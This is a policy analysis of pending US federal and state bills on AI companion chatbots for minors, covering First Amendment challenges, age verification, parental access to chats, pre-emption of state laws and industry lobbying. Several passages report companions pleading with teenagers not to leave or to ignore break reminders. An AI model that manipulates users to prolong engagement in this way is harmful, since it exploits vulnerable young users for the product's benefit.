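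Higher courts have not settled the matter, and their rulings so far offer weak support for a federal law covering every major chatbot. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law during the appeal without giving reasons, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional. In the Ohio case, two appeals judges rejected the challenge for different reasons. One thought the consent rule survived strict scrutiny, while the other thought the challengers had not produced enough evidence about how the rule affected different platforms.

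A narrower rule would be safer under the First Amendment. California requires parental consent only for personalised feeds, so a teenager whose parents refuse can still use the platform. Congress could require consent for daily rewards or long-term memory and leave the basic chatbot open to teenagers.

### Disclosures

Courts apply a more lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, when the government requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own product. The disclosure "You are talking to an AI" is clearly factual, and showing it once at the start of a conversation imposes little burden.

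The companies' best objection is that the test usually applies to commercial speech, and a bedtime story or a role-play is not an advertisement. That objection would be stronger against a rule that interrupts the story every few minutes than against one that requires a small label outside the chat, because the label would let the chatbot stay in character.

Warnings about harm are much riskier. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports that a court blocked the state's notices about health effects. The Fifth Circuit also blocked Texas's health warnings for pornography sites, because experts disagreed about the science. Bilyk's *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (2026) reports a lawsuit against California's warning labels for social media. Research on companions is even less settled, so a label warning of addiction would probably face similar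 First Amendment problems.

### Notifications, rewards and badges

Of the bans in Markey's bill, the one on rewards for use looks the easiest to defend. A judge in Arkansas found that a ban on endless scrolling was likely constitutional because users could reach the same posts by clicking a button. Similarly, a teenager who stopped receiving a daily reward of in-app currency could still have the same conversations.

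Rules on badges are less certain to survive. A company could argue that "30 days together" gives the user a particular piece of information, just as a like count does, and cite the Ninth Circuit's decision to apply strict scrutiny to a rule on like counts.

Limits on notifications are even more vulnerable because notifications contain words. California lost its ban on sending them to minors at night and during school hours. In a separate suit over social media harm, a federal judge dismissed claims about the timing and clustering of platforms' notifications of their own content, because companies could not comply without changing when and how much they published. Markey's ban is broader than California's because it applies at all hours and even to reminders that a student has asked for. An exception for requested reminders would make it easier to defend.

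CCIA objects that the Commerce Committee's bills rely on vague standards that would chill lawful speech. That objection is weak against a ban on daily rewards but fair against some other provisions. The Ninth Circuit found parts of California's children's design code likely too vague because companies could not tell what was "materially detrimental" to a child's wellbeing. The CHAT Act 2.0's duty to take reasonable measures against "emotional dependency" could be challenged on similar grounds.

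Markey's time limits on memory are at least clear. But the Supreme Court has treated restrictions on how a business uses information as restrictions on speech, so a court might still ask whether shorter memory protects children. The government would find little support in the two trials that tested AI memory with adults.

### Why pleas to stay are hard to ban

The best evidence concerns manipulative replies to a user's goodbye, but a rule against those replies looks content-based because it depends on what the character writes. The features that would be easiest to ban have weaker evidence behind them.

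Congress could reduce the First Amendment problem by regulating what companies optimize chatbots for instead of what the chatbots say. For example, it could forbid companies to train or select replies for minors based on how long those replies keep the user in the chat. Davila's reasoning would support such a rule, though a higher court might reject it. The rule would also be harder to enforce, because investigators would need companies' training records and not just a test account.

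Congress could also treat some pleas as deceptive selling. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and a character's claim that it will suffer unless the user pays to continue comes close to being that. The question "You're leaving already?" does not, because it sells nothing and makes no false claim.

### Identity checks and the people they exclude

A leak that linked names to companion accounts could reveal who had an AI lover. If the conversations leaked too, they could reveal who had confided in it about depression or an affair. EFF warns that identity-linked checks put privacy, anonymity and data security at risk, and that some people will give up lawful speech to avoid them.

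The GUARD Act's sponsors can point to its limits on collecting and selling data. If a phone's operating system or an app store supplied the age information, a companion app might never receive a user's passport. This would reduce the damage from a breach of the app, but someone would still hold the documents or have checked them.

EFF adds that millions of Americans lack current government identification, an account at a major bank or reliable access to digital identity systems. The bill also allows other commercially reasonable methods, which could help some of these people if companies were permitted to estimate age from a face or account history. But these estimates would sometimes be wrong, and an adult misclassified as a minor might then need identity documents anyway.

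### Pressure to check ages without a requirement

Markey's bill does not require age checks, and the CHATBOT Act as introduced applies only to minors a company knows about. But under both bills, a company can be treated as knowing that a user is a minor even if it doesn't actually know. The CHATBOT Act includes knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that this vague standard, with penalties above $50,000 per violation, would push companies to verify every user's age.

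At that rate, a company with 1,000 accounts that might belong to teenagers could in theory owe more than $50 million, and checking identity documents would look inexpensive by comparison. A court might never impose such a penalty, but a cautious lawyer would still recommend the checks.

Supporters can reasonably answer that if only actual knowledge counted, a company could ignore obvious signs that a user was a child. Markey's assurance that companies need not collect more age information should also help a company that acts sensibly on the information it already has. The CHATBOT Act is harder to defend on this point, because a company needs a way to tell teenagers from adults, and parents from other adults, before it can obtain valid consent.

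*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) sets out ITIF's alternative, in which a parent would mark a child's phone or tablet as belonging to a minor and the device would send that signal to apps. Nobody would have to upload a document, and the burden on adults would be minimal. However, the system depends on parents to switch it on, and a teenager could borrow an unmarked device. Supporters of stricter rules can also cite Jane Doe's testimony that parental controls did not protect her son.

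The flag could still work well alongside Markey's feature bans. A company that received the flag would know the user was a minor and would have to switch off rewards and notifications, while adults would not have to prove their age.

### Teenagers who would lose something useful

EFF gives the example of a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. Under the GUARD Act, the child could lose the storyteller if it counted as a companion, even if the parent approved of it. Teenagers who use companions for creative writing, or because they have nobody to talk to at night, would lose them too.

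Hawley's answer is that companies could still offer minors age-appropriate chatbots. This works for homework and games but is less convincing for emotional support, because a cautious company might block any conversation about feelings. Most of the English pupils who had turned to AI for support already wanted more help than they were getting, so they would not necessarily see a counsellor if they lost the chatbot.

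Supporters can fairly reply that users can feel helped without being safe, and that some of the worst reported conversations began with a companion comforting the user. This is a strong argument for safeguards in emotional conversations, but a weaker one for cutting off every teenager who has them.

### Should parents be able to read the chats?

The CHATBOT Act would let a parent with a family account read everything a child writes. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that this imposes a single federally designed approach on families that differ. Reason Foundation also lists parents' access to conversations among the mandates it thinks would lock one product design into law.

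The sponsors argue that parents can't respond to a danger they don't know about. Someone who had read Sewell Setzer's conversations might have recognised the danger, while a time log would have shown only heavy use.

Other children want secrecy because of their parents. A boy might ask a chatbot how to tell his religious parents that he is gay, or a girl might ask what to do because her father hits her. If they don't know their parents can read every word, the record could put them in danger. The bill as introduced makes no exception for such conversations.

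Courts have not settled whether the government can require this sort of access. The Nebraska judge left the state's monitoring dashboard in place, although it lets parents see posts and messages. A judge in Arkansas blocked a dashboard rule because platforms would have to identify every minor and collect every visitor's age. By that reasoning, the identity checks needed for monitoring could be a bigger legal problem than the monitoring itself.

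Congress could give parents a record of time spent and a warning when a chat shows signs of suicide risk, but keep the rest of the conversation private for older teenagers. A warning could still expose a child to an abusive parent, so the bill would need to let the company alert a crisis service or another trusted adult instead. This would protect teenagers' privacy better than giving parents full access, but it would miss some harmful relationships that a parent would notice by reading the whole log.

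## Where do the bills stand, and what is holding them up?

None of the Senate's chatbot bills had become law by 5 December 2026, and none appears to have had a vote of the full Senate. Any that are not law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. The House has passed a package with milder chatbot rules, but leading senators oppose the package for reasons other than those rules. Negotiations with the White House have also tied child safety to a separate dispute over whether states can keep their own AI laws.

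### The position in early December

The table adds the two broader child-safety bills that compete with the chatbot bills for time and attention.

| Bill | Last major step | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 in April | Votes in the Senate and House |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) | Commerce Committee approved it in August | Votes in the Senate and House |
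| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Commerce Committee approved it in August | Votes in the Senate and House |
| SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | Sponsors unveiled it in June | A committee vote, then both chambers |
| CHAT Act 2.0 (S. 5154) | Sponsors announced it in July | A committee vote, then both chambers |
| Kids Online Safety Act (S. 1748) | Commerce Committee approved it in August | Votes in the Senate and House |
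| KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) | House passed it in June | A vote in the Senate |

The Commerce Committee also approved a bill on AI toys, S. 5171, which would order a study and a plan of action but set no rules for companies.

The quickest way to pass a bill in the Senate is by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. Otherwise, ending debate usually takes 60 votes, and the process can use up several days. The GUARD Act's 22–0 vote in committee suggests it could get 60 votes, but the Senate's leaders would still have to make time for it. As of 21 July, both chambers were due to work on only 33 more days (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*).

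If the GUARD Act expires, Hawley and Blumenthal can introduce the same text again in January, but it would get a new number and have to go back through committee. The Kids Online Safety Act's sponsors already had to start again after the Senate passed an earlier version 91–3 in 2024 and the House never did. The hearing records and negotiated wording will still be useful next year, but some of the negotiators will have gone, including Richard Durbin, the Judiciary Committee's senior Democrat, who retires in January.

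### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill, the NDAA, every year, so members try to attach other legislation to it. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on 17 November that the Senate's version had a child-safety measure in its manager's amendment, a package of changes from the bill's managers. The measure, from Hawley and Durbin, would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp names no chatbot bill in the package. The House would have to accept anything the Senate added.

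Hawley and Durbin introduced another bill on 16 November that could matter more to families suing chatbot companies. It would stop companies from using agreements made before a dispute to force cases about children harmed online into arbitration. Arbitration usually keeps a company's training and test records private. But the senators introduced it less than seven weeks before the end of the Congress.

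### What the House passed

The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). House leaders used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill cleared by 11 votes. It combines 12 earlier bills, one of which, the SAFE BOTs Act, deals with chatbots.

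The version of the SAFE BOTs Act that a House committee approved in March had three main rules, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. Companies would have to disclose that a chatbot is an AI system and advise children to take a break after three hours of continuous chatting. Chatbots also could not pose as licensed professionals. The committee's leaders rewrote parts of the package before the House voted, so the final wording may differ.

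If the advice to take a break appeared every three hours, a boy who talked to a companion from eight until nearly eleven every night would never see it. A teenager who spent 13 hours a day on Character.AI, as one Reddit user did, might see it four times, but none of these rules would stop the character from begging him to ignore it. The CHAT Act 2.0 would suggest breaks at least twice as often.

The package that passed also requires parental controls for chatbots, which makes it closer to the CHATBOT Act than to the GUARD Act. But Roll Call reports that a late revision removed a requirement for verifiable parental consent, which is central to the CHATBOT Act, from the package's provisions on safeguards and parental tools.

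Another late change was that the controls online platforms would have to provide must limit design features that encourage compulsive use, rather than features that result in it. The new wording is probably easier to enforce. Nobody has tested badges or daily rewards separately, so under the old text a company could have argued that no particular feature had been shown to result in compulsive use.

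### The duty of care and whether it covers chatbots

The main dispute between the chambers is about social media. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from a product's design. The harms include eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use. The House bill would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" for a shorter list of dangers, such as sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

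Suppose a 15-year-old watches videos until three every morning because each one starts automatically. KOSA would require the company to consider whether autoplay was contributing to compulsive use and take reasonable measures to reduce the harm. The House bill would require the company to offer controls over such features, but compulsive use is not among the harms its policies must address, so the company might meet its obligations even if nobody used the controls.

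Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who sponsors KOSA, won't accept a bill without the duty of care. At the August markup she called the House version "toothless", as Casper reported. Maria Cantwell fears that the House bill would help social media companies get lawsuits against them thrown out. But 15 children's and medical groups wrote in favour of it on the day it passed, praising its safety and privacy protections.

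KOSA might not cover most chatbots, however. When Cruz described the bill to the Senate Commerce Committee, he listed social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services. He did not list chatbots, which he discussed separately as the subject of the other two bills. His list is a summary, not the legal definition, but it suggests that ChatGPT and Replika would fall outside the duty.

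It is less clear whether the duty covers a companion inside a covered service. A regulator could argue that it applies to everything Instagram or Snapchat offers a child, including their chatbots. Character.AI also looks a little like social media, because users write its characters. If these arguments succeeded, the same companion could be subject to a duty of care on Instagram but not in a standalone app.

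Passing KOSA would therefore not replace the chatbot bills. It would probably do little for a teenager dependent on Replika, and the dispute over KOSA does not settle whether minors should be allowed to use AI companions.

### Two committees with different models

The Senate has not settled that question either, since the Judiciary Committee chose a ban and the Commerce Committee chose parental control and limits on features.

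A company could comply with all three bills by barring a 16-year-old from companions under the GUARD Act, asking her parents for consent to a homework chatbot under the CHATBOT Act, and removing its daily rewards under Markey's bill. But the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act rest on opposite views of whether parents should decide which chatbots their children use.

The definitions would cause more practical trouble. If ChatGPT counts as a companion under the GUARD Act, which it might, a parent's consent under the CHATBOT Act would not be enough to let a teenager use it. The Attorney General would enforce one law and the Federal Trade Commission the other, and they could reach different conclusions about the same product. Senate leaders would need to reconcile the texts or choose between them, and neither committee has an obvious reason to defer to the other.

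After the August markup, Cruz said the committee would seek passage on the Senate floor and continue negotiating with the House, according to Liu. The CHATBOT Act looks easier to combine with the House package than the GUARD Act does, because the House has already passed parental controls for chatbots.

### The state laws at stake

States have moved faster than Congress. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Most will fail, as most state bills do, but Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington had enacted laws on AI companions when MultiState published *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Common requirements include telling users they are talking to an AI, restricting sexual content for children and responding when a user mentions self-harm.

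California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the companion is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companions that could foreseeably harm them.

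New York's legislature went further in June 2026, when it passed S 9051. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the bill would prohibit companies from offering companions to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. It is unclear whether Governor Kathy Hochul has signed it. If it takes effect, New York, one of the largest states, will have roughly the same rules that the GUARD Act proposes for the whole country.

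Some states are also considering rules on engagement itself. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, includes provisions on "user engagement optimization". The Senate bills mostly address that practice through individual features.

### One rule or fifty?

Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state laws would make compliance harder without protecting children well. A company may have to block a 16-year-old in New York but only send her reminders if she moves to California. It also has to work out which state she is in and whether its product counts as a companion there. Large companies can afford lawyers for this more easily than small ones can.

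New York and Washington both require reminders every three hours in long conversations, as California does for minors, so one reminder could satisfy all three states. A ban and a reminder requirement are much harder to reconcile, and only Congress can set a single national rule.

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has had years to regulate social media and has done little. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*, called it a "nonstarter" to pre-empt the states with a mediocre or weak federal law. This is a strong objection to replacing state laws with the SAFE BOTs provisions, but a weaker one to a federal law at least as strict as the state laws it displaced.

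### The White House negotiations

In June 2026, the Trump administration offered to support KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The NO FAKES Act is a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn negotiated over the package.

The scope of the pre-emption was disputed from the start. Sources told The Daily Signal that the discussions extended to state social media protections and state versions of the GUARD Act (*Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, 2026). A White House official said the administration had no position on those proposals.

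If the broad version had passed, it could have left children with less protection from AI companions than they have now. It would have ended New York's ban, if that ban had become law. The federal bills offered in exchange did not include the GUARD Act, and KOSA's duty of care probably doesn't cover a stand-alone companion app. Age verification would help only if a law restricted what a company could offer users it identified as children.

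Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported that the House and Senate remained far apart in the talks, child-safety groups disliked overriding state laws, and factions within the White House disagreed about how much to override. Duball writes that President Trump met Republican senators on 20 July to try to advance an AI package that included the Senate's version of KOSA, but no deal followed before the August markup.

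Broader AI bills have raised the same issue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and give AI companies a duty of care. If that duty covered harms such as dependence, it could apply to companions more directly than KOSA's would.

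By December, the direction had changed. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, including a revised bill from Trahan, would override stronger state laws.

### What would happen to New York's and California's laws?

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | New York's S 9051, if signed |
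|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Keeps those that protect users at least as well | Probably survives |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Keeps those that protect users at least as well | Probably survives |
| KIDS Act, as passed | Keeps stricter ones, according to its negotiators | Probably survives |
| Broad points in the White House talks | Would override state GUARD Acts | Probably falls |
| Trahan and Obernolte's June draft | Would override state AI laws for three years | At risk, depending on exceptions |
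| Senate draft of September | Would override state AI laws | At risk, depending on exceptions |

California's SB 243 is harder to classify than New York's ban. It is weaker than the GUARD Act in that it lets minors use companions, but stronger in that it gives people injured by a violation the right to sue, which the GUARD Act does not. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might find California's less protective and rule that the GUARD Act displaces it. A judge who compared them provision by provision would probably keep the right to sue and the procedure for suicidal users, but the break reminders would no longer matter because companies would have to keep minors off companions anyway.

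The KIDS Act originally pre-empted state law more strongly. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, told the House that the final version was "a floor, not the ceiling" and that states could pass laws with their own duty of care. His statement would help a state defend its law, but judges start with a statute's text. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who opposes the bill, expects companies to use the bill to protect themselves from lawsuits.

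### Lobbying in Washington and the states

Technology companies' trade associations oppose most of these bills, though not equally. CCIA objected to KOSA, the CHATBOT Act and Markey's bill before the August markup. NetChoice called the amended House package a real effort to improve on the Senate's approach but thought it would still violate the First Amendment. An industry source told Roll Call that companies have more experience with a "reasonable" standard than with a duty of care. Even a company that meant to comply could reasonably prefer the familiar standard, since a new legal duty makes lawsuits harder to predict.

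TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported nearly $200,000 in California lobbying in the first half of 2025, while the state was debating SB 243 and AB 1064, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. CCIA spent $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. All four groups worked on both bills, but their totals also cover many others, and the state disclosure records don't show how much went to these two. TechNet separately spent about $10,000 on digital advertisements against AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed.

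Companies can also gain from backing a weak bill. Colorado's Senate passed HB26-1263 on final reading this year, 24–11, and the bill went to the governor. Tech Oversight's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* reports a claim by parents and advocates that Google's lobbyists wrote the bill. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, so the claim needs independent support. The bill's opponents included Cynthia Montoya, the mother of Juliana Peralta, whose case Google and Character.AI settled in January.

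Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found another reason to be suspicious of similar state bills. Arizona's extra rules for children would protect only "an account holder who is a minor", so a company might owe nothing extra to a 14-year-old who used its chatbot without an account. Critics call this a loophole. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objects to these provisions, but on different grounds, which makes it harder to argue that the whole industry sought the bills.

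In *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, Google asks Congress to require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, ban "gamified rewards", and make chatbots pause and direct users to help when a user brings up self-harm. It also wants mandatory, evidence-based "interaction guidelines", which might or might not cover a companion that pleads with a child to stay. The ban on rewards would match the first item on Markey's list, so at least one large company accepts that Congress should prohibit a feature meant to increase use.

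Lobbying may have weakened or delayed some of these bills, but the disputes between the chambers, the committees and the White House could have stopped them even without it. Companies might not gain much if all the bills expired in January, because they would avoid new federal duties but still have to follow state laws. Some may therefore prefer a modest federal law that overrides state laws to no federal law.
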